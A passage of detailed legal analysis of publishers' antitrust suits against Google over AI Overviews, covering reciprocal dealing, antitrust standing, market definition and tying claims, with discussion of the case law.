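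Penske's theory is also hard to limit to publishers like Penske. If allowing crawling in the hope of visits creates an agreement, Google has one with nearly every site in its index, including hobby sites whose owners have never heard of its crawler. That sounds absurd if an agreement means an enforceable contract, because Google might then break millions of contracts every time it changed how it ranks pages.

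The objection is less serious than it looks. An agreement under Section 1 doesn't have to be an enforceable contract (price-fixers can't sue each other for cheating), so ranking changes would not be breaches. The number of sites isn't a problem by itself either, since Google already has standard terms with an enormous number of users. A court could also limit the theory to publishers that knew about Google's condition, objected to it and accepted it anyway. Penske would still have to explain why their acceptance created an agreement when the hobbyist's did not.

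### Did he require a formal contract?

Some reports suggest the publishers lost because they had nothing in writing. Tobitt's headline quotes the phrase "no formal bargain" from the ruling. Rao says the suits "weren’t based on a formal agreement".

Mehta would clearly have been wrong to require a formal contract. In *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court said that an unlawful conspiracy needs "[n]o formal agreement". A nod between competitors can be enough. Companies that break antitrust law on purpose rarely write it down, so most of them would escape liability if courts required a written agreement.

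The reported reasoning suggests a less demanding test than a signed contract. Singh, who has written the most detailed legal account of the ruling, says that Mehta found no plausible allegation that Google had agreed to provide traffic in exchange for content. That test requires a commitment, but not necessarily a formal one. Mehta also considered whether years of past dealing implied an agreement, which he would have had no reason to do if only a signed contract would suffice. He most likely used "formal bargain" to describe what was missing from the facts, and then found no informal agreement either.

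The distinction would matter on appeal. The D.C. Circuit would probably reverse a ruling that required a written agreement. It would find it harder to fault a judge who looked for any commitment from Google and found none, although it would decide without deferring to Mehta whether the complaints were sufficient.

### Whether giving in to a condition should count

Mehta's reasoning works well for half of the alleged bargain, Google's supposed promise of traffic, but less well for the other half, the condition Google attached to being in Search at all. A food critic who eats free has promised nothing. If a critic says "I will consider reviewing you only if I can publish your recipes" and the owner hands them over, the critic still hasn't promised a review, but the two seem to have agreed on something.

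Google's condition is fairly definite. Until Google began testing a separate switch in June 2026, a publisher who wanted a full listing in Search had to leave its content available for AI Overviews. Google controlled the rule, publishers knew about it, and Mehta had acknowledged in 2025 that they could not realistically leave Search. That remark is hard to reconcile with his finding that publishers acceded "voluntarily", unless he meant only that they had originally accepted free crawling, long before AI. The word "acceded" is also awkward, since someone who accedes to a price has normally accepted a term.

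In the *Helena* ruling, Mehta had also come close to Penske's description of the arrangement. He rejected the newspapers' tying claim and wrote that their facts looked more like "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another", as quoted by Press Gazette. Penske and Chegg could have read this as support for calling the arrangement reciprocal dealing. But Mehta was only describing the kind of claim the newspapers' theory resembled, and did not say they had shown a sale.

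Both sides can cite the Supreme Court on whether unwilling compliance is an agreement. In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), muffler dealers complained about restrictions in their franchise agreements with Midas. The Court said that each dealer could allege a combination with Midas from the day he "unwillingly complied". Penske did not cite *Perma Life* in its February brief, although the case supports the fourth step of its argument better than *Viamedia* does. The Court later overruled a different part of *Perma Life*.

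*Systemcare v. Wang Laboratories* (1997) also helps the publishers. Wang sold software support to some customers only if they also bought hardware maintenance. A federal appeals court in Denver held that a buyer who accepts such a package under pressure has made an agreement under Section 1.

However, the dealers and Wang's customers had signed contracts, and the only dispute was whether a term they had resisted could count as part of an agreement. The publishers have no contract that could include Google's condition. The zero price hurts their case most here, because when money changes hands, the sale itself is an agreement, and a court can go straight to whether its terms are lawful.

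The Court has required stronger proof of an agreement when there is no such contract term. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), it held that a manufacturer could announce the prices it wanted shops to charge and stop supplying any that charged less. A shop that kept to the prices to avoid being cut off had not necessarily agreed to them. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a case between a herbicide maker and a discount distributor, the Court added that proving an agreement requires evidence that the manufacturer sought the distributor's acceptance and that the distributor communicated it.

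Google fits the *Colgate* pattern fairly closely. It publishes its rules, each publisher decides whether to stay, and Google doesn't ask publishers to agree. Penske could reply that Google does ask, in a sense, because Googlebot checks a site's robots.txt file before it crawls and treats the lack of a block as permission. A publisher that uses the file to block OpenAI's crawler but not Googlebot has made a deliberate choice. But the file shows only which crawlers may enter, not whether the publisher accepts AI Overviews or objects to them but needs the search traffic.

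Courts have good reason to require more than compliance. Every company sets terms, and its customers or suppliers accept them or leave. If acceptance always counted as an agreement, almost any decision by a single company could become a Section 1 case, and the separate, more demanding rules for single companies under Section 2 would lose much of their purpose. The drawback is that a company powerful enough to impose terms without negotiating can escape a rule that would apply to a weaker company that had to bargain for them. A publisher with enough leverage to negotiate a contract with Google would have had an agreement to challenge.

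On the facts Penske pleaded, Mehta was probably right that Google had not committed to sending traffic. He is less convincing on the condition, because under *Perma Life* publishers have a respectable argument that yielding to pressure is enough to form an agreement. That grievance fits better under a theory that doesn't require a reciprocal exchange. Even tying requires a condition but not an exchange, though it has other difficulties here.

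Penske also brought its reciprocal dealing claim under Section 2, which a single company can violate alone. But according to Singh, Mehta treated an agreement as part of what reciprocal dealing means. If so, Penske would still have to show an agreement under Section 2.

### Facts that could make a better complaint

Penske based its argument for an agreement on Google's public statements and internal documents, and on the general history of the web. Penske did not point to any exchange in which Google stated its terms and Penske accepted them. Evidence of such an exchange would make a new complaint much stronger.

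The most useful evidence would be correspondence. Suppose *Variety*'s publisher had written to Google asking to stay in Search but leave AI Overviews, Google had replied that being in Search meant being in AI Overviews too, and the publisher had written back that it would stay on those terms. That exchange would come close to meeting both parts of the *Monsanto* test. Publishers would not need discovery to get such letters, because they would have their own copies. Larger publishers are more likely to have them, since they tend to have contacts at Google.

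It would also help if a publisher had blocked Googlebot, lost its traffic and then let Google back in on the old terms. That publisher would resemble the cable companies in *Viamedia*, which held out before giving in. The episode would not prove that Google promised anything, but it would give the court a dated act showing that the publisher accepted the condition, so the court would not have to infer acceptance from silence.

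Publishers could also look for written terms. Many use Google's tools for site owners, such as those for submitting lists of pages for indexing, and some have had separate licensing or news agreements with Google. A clause that linked inclusion in Search to the use of content for AI would supply much of what Penske lacked. General terms of service would help less if, as seems likely, they gave Google broad rights and included no promises about visits.

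A new plaintiff could also describe the exchange differently. Penske said that Google supplied "Search Referral Traffic", which made Google's lack of control over clicks a central issue. The new plaintiff could say that Google supplies a place in its index, which Google does control. This would answer part of Mehta's reasoning, but the plaintiff would still need evidence that Google had committed to providing the place, and would have to redefine the market around a different product.

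Google's newer deals with publishers may provide some of the missing written evidence of an agreement. PYMNTS, citing The Verge, reports that Google has begun a pilot in which it pays roughly 100 publishers for their contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. If Google told any of them during negotiations that their place in Search depended on signing, that would be strong evidence of a reciprocal deal. Otherwise, the contracts could help Google by showing what an agreement with a publisher looks like and that Penske did not have one.

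## Were publishers harmed in a market that antitrust law protects?

Besides an agreement with Google, Penske and Chegg needed antitrust standing, which a private company must have to sue under the Sherman Act. Six months before ruling on their cases, Mehta had held that two newspaper companies had no standing to sue over Google's search monopoly. He had found in 2024 that Google kept that monopoly illegally, but newspapers do not run search engines, and he did not accept that they buy anything from one.

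### Losses that antitrust law does not count

The main rule comes from *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a large maker of bowling equipment, took over bowling centres that could not pay for equipment they had bought on credit. Pueblo, which owned competing centres, argued that the takeovers were illegal mergers, and that without them the failing centres would have closed and Pueblo would have gained their customers. The Supreme Court held that even if the mergers were illegal, Pueblo could not recover the profits it would have made from those customers. Pueblo had lost money because its competitors stayed open, and the purpose of antitrust law is to preserve competition.

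The Court said a plaintiff must show antitrust injury, meaning harm that is "of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent" and that flows from what makes the defendant's conduct unlawful. Google's default contracts were unlawful because they kept rival search engines away from users. A rival that lost users and an advertiser that had to pay more for search ads have both suffered harm of that type. A magazine that loses readers to an AI Overview may also be worse off because of Google's power, but it has to show more than that causal link.

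*Associated General Contractors v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983) made the test more demanding. Carpenters' unions alleged that an association of building contractors had pressured landowners and other builders to hire non-union firms. The Supreme Court held that the unions could not sue, partly because the unionised firms that lost the work were more direct victims. The D.C. Circuit has drawn five factors from the case: how direct the plaintiff's injury is, whether the damages are speculative, whether there are more direct victims, whether the defendant might pay twice for the same harm, and how hard it would be to divide the damages among everyone affected.

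A year earlier, the Court had let someone sue who was neither a competitor nor the target of the alleged conspiracy. Carol McCready's health insurer, Blue Shield of Virginia, paid for psychotherapy by psychiatrists but generally not by psychologists. She alleged that Blue Shield had conspired with psychiatrists to keep psychologists out of the market. In *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982), the Court held that she could sue over her unreimbursed bills. Her loss was "inextricably intertwined" with the psychologists' because the alleged conspirators hurt psychologists by refusing to reimburse their patients.

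### The newspapers' suit: *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*

Helena World Chronicle publishes the 155-year-old *Helena World* in Arkansas and the online *Monroe County Argus*. Emmerich Newspapers, based in Mississippi, has 25 print newspapers and 22 websites, as Tobitt reports in *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (2026). Helena World Chronicle's publisher, Andrew Bagley, says in the Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now* that he runs three papers with two part-time staff and some freelancers, while also teaching history and working as athletic director at a community college.

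The two companies sued in late 2023 and amended their complaint in May 2024. They claimed that Google had used its search monopoly to become "the world's largest news publisher", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out News Publishers' Monopoly Claims Against Google*. They wanted to represent every US publisher of text-based online news that Google had indexed since November 2019.

One of their examples did not involve AI. The *Helena World* obtained controversial body-camera footage through a public records request and posted it online. According to the complaint, people who found the video through Google ended up at a YouTube channel that had copied it, and Google owns YouTube.

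The newspapers accused Google of maintaining its search monopoly through what they called a "monopoly broth" of misconduct. The alleged misconduct included the default contracts that Mehta would condemn in August 2024 and the free use of news content. They separately challenged Google's 2016 agreement with Apple, saying Google had paid Apple to stay out of search. They also claimed that Google had monopolized online news or was trying to, that it had engaged in illegal tying, and that three of its acquisitions were unlawful. They asked for damages, an opt-out from AI Overviews that would not lower their sites' ranking, and a requirement that Google get publishers' consent before training AI on their content.

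Mehta dismissed every claim on 20 March 2026. His dismissal of the search-market claims would have most surprised anyone who expected his 2024 ruling to help publishers, because in those claims the newspapers were challenging some of the contracts he had already found illegal.

### Neither suppliers nor customers of the search market

The newspapers said they took part in the search market as suppliers, because Google needs their articles for its index. Mehta accepted that a supplier can suffer antitrust injury. For example, if all the dairies in a region agree to pay less for milk, farmers lose money in the market where the dairies have stopped competing.

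But a supplier usually has no claim when competition weakens among the businesses it sells to. Suppose a dominant bakery illegally drives other bakeries out of business. Those bakeries can sue, but the miller who sold them flour generally cannot. Mehta took this rule from *West Penn Allegheny v. UPMC* (2010), a dispute among hospitals and a health insurer in Pittsburgh, and treated the newspapers as suppliers like the miller. The newspapers themselves defined the search market as the search engines that people use to find information. They had suffered lost profits, higher costs and lost licensing fees as publishers of news, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that these harms were "not within the general search services market at all".

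The comparison with the miller is imperfect because the newspapers complained less about losing buyers than about the remaining buyer paying too little. Their position is closer to that of the milk farmers. In *West Penn*, the appeals court let the hospital system sue over low payments, which the system blamed on a conspiracy between the insurer and a rival hospital system. The newspapers began to make a similar argument by saying that they could have bargained for better terms if search engines had to compete. But Mehta found that they "offer little in response" to Google on this point, and he rejected the supplier theory.

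The newspapers also described themselves as customers who bought search traffic with content. Mehta thought they could not be both suppliers and customers, because the traffic would then be both the product and the payment. This objection is not very convincing, since any barter can be described the same way. A farmer who swaps eggs for flour both sells eggs and buys flour.

Mehta's reasoning about the facts was stronger. The newspapers alleged no written or oral agreement to buy traffic, and had called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which hardly suggests a deliberate purchase. He wrote that Google generally does not pay to crawl the web "in dollars or in kind with search traffic". At most, publishers made their pages available in the hope that people would click. In September he rejected Penske's and Chegg's reciprocal dealing claims for much the same reason, so the March opinion was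 an early warning about the weakest part of their case.

The newspapers did allege one written term, under which publishers who use Publisher Center and Search Console, two of Google's tools for site owners, must give Google a permanent, royalty-free licence to the content they submit. Mehta recounted this allegation but did not treat the licence as a purchase of traffic. By the newspapers' account, Google gave publishers access to its tools in return, not a promise of visits.

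### The challenge to Google's acquisitions

Google bought Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and DeepMind in 2014. The newspapers challenged all three purchases under the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A plaintiff normally has four years to seek damages, but the newspapers sued nine years after the last purchase.

The newspapers argued that the time limit for suing had restarted because Google was using the acquired companies in new ways, such as for AI summaries on Android phones and YouTube. Some courts accept this argument when a buyer changes what it does with an acquisition. In one case, Adobe had bought FreeHand, a drawing program that competed with its own Illustrator, then stopped developing it and took features from it. Mehta found nothing similar here. He reasoned that if every new feature restarted the time limit, there would in effect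 be no limit. The acquisitions "may very well have been anticompetitive", he wrote, but the newspapers sued 10 to 20 years too late.

The time limit applied only to the newspapers' claim about the acquisitions, which Mehta also rejected on other grounds. Penske did not challenge any acquisitions, so this part of the ruling did not affect its case. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026) could give the impression that the newspapers had sued too late on all their claims.

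### How Penske and Chegg tried to avoid the same result

The most important difference between Penske's and Chegg's suits and the newspapers' was their main claim. Penske said that Google's reciprocal dealing harmed it in the markets for AI content, where Penske is a seller. *Helena*'s reasoning about suppliers to the search market does not directly apply to that claim.

Penske's monopoly maintenance claim was much closer to *Helena*, because it concerned the search market. Penske filed its brief five weeks before the *Helena* opinion and so could not respond to it, but it made three arguments for standing that were fuller than any Mehta credited the newspapers with making.

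Penske first argued that the supply of content and the search engine built on it were "two sides of the same market". On this view, Google's power over users and its power over publishers come from the same source, and a publisher that Google underpays is a direct victim. Penske distinguished *West Penn* as a case in which the injury and the restraint on competition occurred in separate markets. But Penske also called itself both a supplier of content and a purchaser of traffic, a combination that Mehta later called impossible.

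As a fallback, Penske compared itself to Carol McCready. It said that Google weakens its rivals by getting for free what some of them have to buy, so the underpayment of publishers is an essential part of the harm to competition. The argument has some force, because the money Google saves is the money publishers don't receive. But Blue Shield's refusal to pay gave patients a reason to avoid psychologists, whereas Google's refusal to pay Penske gives Penske no reason to avoid OpenAI and, if anything, makes a paying customer more attractive. Mehta also wrote in a *Helena* footnote that Bing and DuckDuckGo can acquire news content "just as Google does". Penske could answer that it had described actual licensing deals, while the newspapers had not alleged any effect on Google's rivals.

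Third, Penske argued that all five factors from the carpenters' case favoured it. This argument is more persuasive for the unpaid fees than for the lost traffic. Only Penske could claim the fee that Google might have paid for *Variety*'s reviews, so Google is unlikely to have to pay it twice. Lost traffic has several possible causes, which a court would have to separate. For monopoly maintenance in particular, rival search engines are also more obvious victims than publishers. Penske replied that the existence of another possible plaintiff does not by itself prevent it from suing, citing *Apple v. Pepper* (2019), in which the Supreme Court let iPhone owners sue Apple over app prices even though app developers might have claims of their own.

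Mehta dismissed both companies' monopoly maintenance claims in September, and he could have done so just by following *Helena*. Penske's theory that it bought traffic depended on an agreement that he did not find. He had already rejected the theory that publishers supplied content to the search market, although Penske defended it better. Chegg was in a similar position because it lost subscribers as a seller of homework help, not as a participant in search.

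If an appeals court disagreed with *Helena* about suppliers, it could revive part of the monopoly maintenance claims. Penske and Chegg would still have to show that using publishers' content without paying for it helps Google keep its search monopoly.

### Defining a market

Lawyers define an antitrust market by what buyers would accept as a substitute. If a town's only bakery raised its prices by 5% and enough people switched to the supermarket's bread, the two would be in the same market. Courts also use practical signs that the Supreme Court listed in *Brown Shoe v. United States* (1962), such as whether the industry treats a product as distinct and whether the product has its own customers and prices.

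The plaintiff has to define a market broad enough to include real substitutes but narrow enough to exclude largely unrelated products. Judges prefer to decide market definition on evidence, and Penske stressed that they rarely dismiss a complaint on that ground alone.

### Why Google did not have 66% of online news

In *Helena*, Mehta assumed that online news was a proper market and looked at Google's share of it. The newspapers put that share at 66%, based on all US visits to what they called the top 215 news sites between March 2023 and March 2024. Google's share came from Google.com and YouTube, which together had 767.8 billion visits. Reddit was next with 4.5%, followed by Facebook with 4.2%.

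Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful" because the newspapers had counted every visit as a visit for news, including visits to watch an old music video on YouTube or discuss cookies on Reddit. Nearly 12% of Google queries are attempts to reach a particular website, and about 20% are about products or services. The figure for Google.com also included visits to the Gemini chatbot. The newspapers seemed to have left out mobile apps, which many people use to read *The New York Times* or CNN.

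The newspapers answered that Google's lead was so large that it would survive any correction, but their own figures make that doubtful. The other sites on the list had roughly 395 billion visits. If one in 20 visits to Google and YouTube had been for news, and every visit to the other sites still counted, Google's share would have been about 9%. With the other sites counted the same way, Google would have had half the market only if more than half of all visits to Google and YouTube had been for news. The true share would be somewhat higher than this method suggests, because many visits to Reddit and Facebook were not for news either, but the complaint gave a judge no way to estimate it.

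Even a reliable figure of 66% would not have been enough, because a company with a large share has little power over prices if competitors can easily enter the market. The newspapers had conceded that it is "relatively easy to enter the online news market". They also alleged that many news sites fail and that larger ones have an advantage, but Mehta did not think this showed that Google could keep new competitors out.

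The publishers' best reply is that a court should not expect precise market data before discovery. In *Fotobom v. Google* (2024), Mehta let claims about Google's Android keyboard proceed on rough evidence of its market share, such as download figures and how many phones came with the keyboard installed, though he described that decision as a "close call". But the newspapers' figure was based on total visits, and even more precise data on total visits would not have measured how many people came for news. A survey of where people get their news, or data on clicks from news queries, would have been a better starting point.

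### The markets Penske proposed

Penske did not rely on total visits, and it described several markets instead of one. Google has a different role in each.

| Proposed market | What is exchanged | Google's alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Search referral traffic | Visits to publishers' sites from search results | Dominant seller |
| Content for search indexes | Access to publishers' pages for indexing | Dominant buyer |
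| AI content | Rights to use articles for republishing, training or grounding | Buyer that pays nothing |
| Online publishing | Information that people read online | Competitor of publishers |

Google argued that search referral traffic is not a market, because publishers can also reach readers through social media and direct visits and because Google does not sell referrals. Penske pointed out that Mehta had already held that social media is not an adequate substitute for a search engine. It also cited a 1995 California decision that accepted a market for physician referrals. Google cited other medical cases in which appeals courts rejected such markets, but those courts had evidence before them.

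Mehta's finding was about people who search, so it helps Penske less than it seems to. The customers in a market for referrals are publishers, who may care mainly about how many readers arrive and how much money each brings in. The *Helena* newspapers alleged that more people reached both the *Helena World* and *The New York Times* directly than through Google. Penske's best answer is that a publisher cannot simply produce more direct visits when search traffic falls. If losing Google's traffic would do lasting damage that other sources could not repair, those sources are poor substitutes even if they are large.

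Penske said that Google's monopoly over search users also makes it the only important buyer of content for search indexes, and that the zero price it pays publishers proves its power. Google answered that publishers can deal with other search engines and license their content for other purposes. Penske relied on *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted at an early stage that there could be a separate market for the labour of oil industry professionals, even though some could have worked elsewhere. Similarly, payments from AI companies for training data do not make Google pay more for indexing. The zero price is weaker evidence of Google's power, because small search engines with no market power can also index most of the web for free.

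AI content was probably Penske's strongest proposed market, because AI companies already pay for content. Penske divided it into three markets, one for each use. Google objected that one article can serve several uses. Penske replied that it mattered little whether the court recognized three markets or one, because Google would be using its power in search to avoid paying either way.

Google's more serious objection was that it had not stopped anyone else from buying the same content. Penske replied that it did not need to show that Google had done so, because a seller that receives less than the competitive price has suffered antitrust injury. It cited *Knevelbaard Dairies v. Kraft Foods* (2000), which allowed milk producers to sue cheese makers accused of conspiring to hold down prices. The case supports Penske on standing, but the cheese makers had allegedly agreed not to compete with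 each other. Penske accused only Google, and Penske's own evidence suggests that other AI companies are still competing for content.

Penske defined the online publishing market as "news articles, periodicals, reports, and other types of information that is made available online". It excluded print and argued that online publishers need particular skills, such as building websites and ranking well in search results. Google said the definition was too broad. The last part seems to cover almost anything online, including recipes, bus timetables and album reviews.

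Products can share a market even if they cannot replace one another. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court put burglar alarms and fire alarms connected to a central monitoring station in the same market, although neither can substitute for the other. Penske quoted *Grinnell* through Mehta's own decision in *FTC v. Sysco* (2015), where he accepted a market for distributors that supply restaurants with a full range of food and other goods. Restaurants have a reason to order many things from one distributor, but Penske did not identify a similar reason for grouping everything people read online.

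### Why the claims about online publishing failed

Penske's claim of attempted monopolization depended on that last market. To prove such a claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant engaged in anticompetitive conduct, specifically intended to gain a monopoly and had a dangerous probability of succeeding. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the Supreme Court held that unfair conduct alone is not enough, and that courts must assess the probability of success in a defined market. According to 久遠, Mehta rejected the claim in September because Penske had defined the market too vaguely.

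Even with a clearer market definition, Penske would still have had to show that Google was close to a monopoly. Penske offered no figure for Google's share of online publishing. It argued that the share was bound to grow as publishers lost revenue and produced less, and that newcomers would eventually need costly AI systems to compete. It also cited *Microsoft* for the rule that barriers to entry need not exist yet if the company would probably create them once it became dominant. But the D.C. Circuit overturned the attempted monopolization finding in *Microsoft* because the government had not properly defined a market for web browsers or shown that barriers would protect it.

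The *Helena* newspapers tried to prove a share of online news with a flawed figure, while Penske avoided giving any figure for a much larger market. A judge could reasonably find both approaches too speculative. Penske's best response was that the danger lies in where the industry is heading, and that courts may consider its "probable development". If courts wait until most publishers have closed, an order against Google may come too late to help them. But a plaintiff making that argument must still identify which publishers compete with one another.

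A monopoly leveraging claim seemed to avoid part of this problem. As Penske described it, a company breaks the law if it uses a monopoly in one market to gain an advantage in another, even if it is not about to monopolize the second market. Google argued that the Supreme Court had ruled out this theory. Penske replied that some courts still accept it, including one in Washington in 2018, and that Google had cited no case that rejected it after a court had found that the defendant illegally kept its first monopoly.

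That distinction has some appeal, since no one disputed Google's power in search. But under *Trinko*, Penske needed nearly the same proof for leveraging as for attempted monopolization, and a vague definition of online publishing would undermine both claims. Campbell (2026) writes in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic* that neither suit made a compelling case that Google was leveraging its search monopoly, although a complaint only has to be plausible.

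A new complaint could name a smaller market, such as entertainment news or product reviews, and estimate how much of the reading in that market now happens on Google. Entertainment news would be an awkward choice for Penske because it owns *Variety*, *The Hollywood Reporter*, *Deadline* and *IndieWire*, and might itself have the most obvious market power in news about the film and television business.

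## Are AI Overviews a separate product from Google Search?

Penske's tying claim alleged that anyone who wants Google's search engine has to take AI Overviews with it. Because this claim concerned people who search, Penske did not have to show that Google had promised publishers any traffic. But a tying claim requires two separate products, and Mehta held that Penske had plausibly described only one.

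### The test of separate demand

In *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958), a railway sold and leased land, usually on condition that buyers and tenants ship what they produced there on its trains. The Supreme Court described a tie as the sale of one product on condition that the buyer also takes a different one, or at least agrees not to get it from anyone else. A plaintiff who wants a court to condemn a tie outright must show that there are two separate products, that the seller has market power in the first, that the seller forces buyers to take the second, and that the tie affects a substantial volume of commerce. Google did not dispute its power in search at this stage, so most of the argument was about the other three requirements.

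Almost anything can be described as a bundle. Shoe shops, for example, sell left shoes only with right shoes. Courts usually decide whether two things are separate products by using the test from *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans had an exclusive contract with one firm of anaesthetists, so its surgical patients had to use that firm. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist whom the hospital had turned away, called this a tying arrangement. The hospital said it was selling a single package.

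The Supreme Court said the answer depends on the "character of the demand" for the two items, not on how closely they work together. It counted surgery and anaesthesia as two products because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist, even though hardly anyone wants an anaesthetic without an operation. Hyde still lost because 70% of patients living in the area went to other hospitals, so this one lacked the power to force patients to buy the two together.

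In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Court added that for two items to count as separate products, enough people must want them separately to make it efficient for a company to supply them separately. Kodak argued that there was no demand for copier parts separate from repairs. The Court replied that, by this logic, cameras and film could never be separate products.

The test works less well when a company builds one product into another, as Microsoft did with its browser. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit looked at whether buyers wanted to choose the second item separately, and whether companies without market power sold the two items separately. Both points counted against Microsoft. Many people wanted to pick their own browser, and some employers wanted computers with none. Other operating system makers often included a browser, but let customers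 leave it out or remove it.

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless distrusted the separate-demand test. When a company first combines two products, demand for them will always seem separate, because until then people had to buy them separately. The first carmaker to include a starter motor, for example, would have looked guilty of tying. The appeals court therefore told the trial court to weigh the bundle's harms against its benefits, and the Justice Department soon dropped the tying claim.

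*Microsoft* helps Penske show that there are two products, but makes it harder for Penske to win after that. However, the D.C. Circuit limited its more lenient approach to software that serves as a platform for other companies' programs, as Windows does. Google Search is not obviously such a platform, though the same worry may apply.

### Five versions of the tie

The plaintiffs in the three suits described the tie in different ways, and Mehta suggested a version of his own.

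| Version | What Google supplies | What it allegedly ties to that | Mehta's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Helena*, complaint | Search traffic | Publishers' content | Google is the one buying the content |
| *Helena*, later brief | Search | AI Overviews | One product |
| *Helena*, as Mehta reinterpreted it | Search traffic | Gemini chatbot | Publishers buy nothing from Gemini |
| Chegg and Penske, as Singh describes it | Search traffic | Publishers' content for AI | Google does not promise any amount of traffic |
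| Penske's separate tying claim | Search | AI Overviews | One product |

The newspapers' complaint in *Helena* alleged that Google tied search traffic to the supply of news content. When Google moved to dismiss, their lawyers wrote that they had "inartfully pled" the claim and had meant AI Overviews. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that a plaintiff cannot rewrite its claim in a brief and treated the original version as abandoned, but Mehta still considered all the versions.

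The original version fails because publishers don't have to buy a second product. The landowners in the railway case bought land and then had to buy transport too, whereas a publisher gets traffic and gives Google articles. Mehta wrote that, "if anything, it is Google who is 'buying'" the content. Publishers were customers for both products in Judge Brinkema's advertising case, which *In Re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (Castel, 2025) summarises. Mehta had let a more conventional tying claim against Google proceed in *Fotobom*, where phone makers and carriers who needed Google's most popular Android apps allegedly had to install its keyboard too.

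This objection matters because a conventional tie takes customers away from rival sellers of the second product, whereas a demand for content can hurt rivals only if it stops them from getting the content. Mehta cited Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp's leading antitrust treatise, which says courts have regarded such demands as "hard bargaining" and never condemned them outright. Penske's best answer is the sugar-beet case, *Betaseed*, in which the court treated such a demand much like a tie.

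Singh counts the exchange of traffic for AI content as a tying theory in Chegg's and Penske's suits too. In its brief, Penske describes that exchange as reciprocal dealing and puts the words "tying" and "tied" in quotation marks when discussing the markets involved. Under either label, the theory met the same objection, that Google had not committed to supplying traffic.

In Penske's separate claim, the person searching is a more natural buyer, because they get both Search and AI Overviews from Google in exchange for their attention. Penske is not that buyer, but says it was harmed as a competitor in online publishing, where AI Overviews draw readers away from its articles.

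### Mehta's answer: one results page, one product

Mehta explained his reasoning most fully in a footnote to the March opinion. A Google results page can include ordinary links, advertisements, specialised results such as local listings, and an AI Overview. He found it "hard to imagine" that people want one type of result separately from Google Search as a whole. He wrote that if AI Overviews were a separate product, every other type of result on the page could be one too.

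The *Helena* newspapers had given the judge little reason to treat AI Overviews as a separate product from Search. They asserted that the two were separate, but their complaint called AI Overviews a search feature and showed them at the top of a results page. In September he reached the same conclusion about Penske's claim and, Singh reports, saw Search and its AI features as one integrated product.

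At the hearing in Penske's case, Google's lawyers repeatedly called AI Overviews a "product improvement". Mehta replied that product improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny", according to posts that Search Engine Journal collected. That remark is consistent with his ruling, because a redesign can violate Section 2 without being a tying arrangement.

Mehta's point about other types of result is a good warning, since there is no separate demand for the sixth link on a page, but it proves less than he suggests. The demand test applies to particular items, and some items on a results page plainly have their own customers. People use Google Maps and flight-comparison sites without first running a general search. A court could treat maps as a separate product without treating every link and snippet as one.

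### Do people want them apart?

Penske offered considerably more evidence than the newspapers. It first argued that the two products have different purposes, because a search engine sends people to other websites while an AI Overview is designed to keep them on Google. This is the least useful part of its argument, because two features of one product can also have different purposes, as a car's accelerator and brake do.

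Google's own history is somewhat better evidence. It ran a search engine for more than two decades without AI Overviews, which shows that a company can supply search without them. But the *Microsoft* court distrusted this kind of evidence, since carmakers had also sold cars for years without starter motors.

Penske also pointed to companies such as OpenAI, which sell AI answers without offering a general search engine. Their popularity shows that many people want AI answers without a page of links. Those services often search the web before answering, but two products can be separate even when one depends on the other, as anaesthesia depends on surgery. A harder problem for Penske is that ChatGPT and AI Overviews may not be the same kind of product. Mehta wrote in *Helena* that AI Overviews "today is not a chatbot". Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a letter or plan a holiday does not show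 demand for a summary above search results.

The more important half of the question is whether people want search without AI answers. Penske cited a help page from DuckDuckGo, which lets users switch off AI features because, in its words, "not everyone wants AI" in their search results. This resembles the evidence in *Microsoft* that rival operating systems came with browsers customers could remove. Google answered that other search companies also bundle AI answers with their search engines. Penske objected that this went beyond the complaint, and said several search engines have no AI answers or make them optional. However, DuckDuckGo is small, and the existence of the setting does not show how many people use it.

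Google introduced a filter called Web in May 2024, the month it launched AI Overviews, that shows a page of links with no overview. The filter suggests that some people want plain search results and that Google can easily supply them. But it weakens Penske's case on coercion, because a user who dislikes AI Overviews can avoid them. Penske could reply that people have to choose the filter and that most never change a default, as Mehta found in the government's case.

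Penske also quoted Mehta, who wrote in the 2025 remedies opinion that "GenAI products have emerged as a competitive threat" to traditional search engines, and in December 2025 that the two "are not completely interchangeable". Penske took these remarks to mean that AI and search are separate products in separate markets.

The judge was mainly comparing search engines with chatbots, so his remarks do not go that far. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* quotes his finding that chatbots "perform an information-retrieval function" like that of search engines, though they can also do other things, such as generating images. In the same opinion, he called AI Overviews "a GenAI search feature". On this point, the remedies rulings help Google more than Penske.

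Even so, Penske had a respectable argument that the question should have gone to discovery. Courts usually treat whether products are separate as a question of fact, and Penske had described companies that supply each product without the other. Mehta's reasoning fit the thin allegations in *Helena* better. If the D.C. Circuit disagreed with him, it could follow its own approach in *Microsoft* by accepting that there might be two products and considering the benefits of combining them at a later stage.

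### What *Yelp v. Google* decided

Penske relied on a California case that the review site Yelp brought against Google in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* describes Yelp's complaint. When someone searches for a nearby restaurant, Google often puts its own local results in a large box, called a OneBox, above links to Yelp and other sites. Yelp said this tied Google's local search service to its general search engine.

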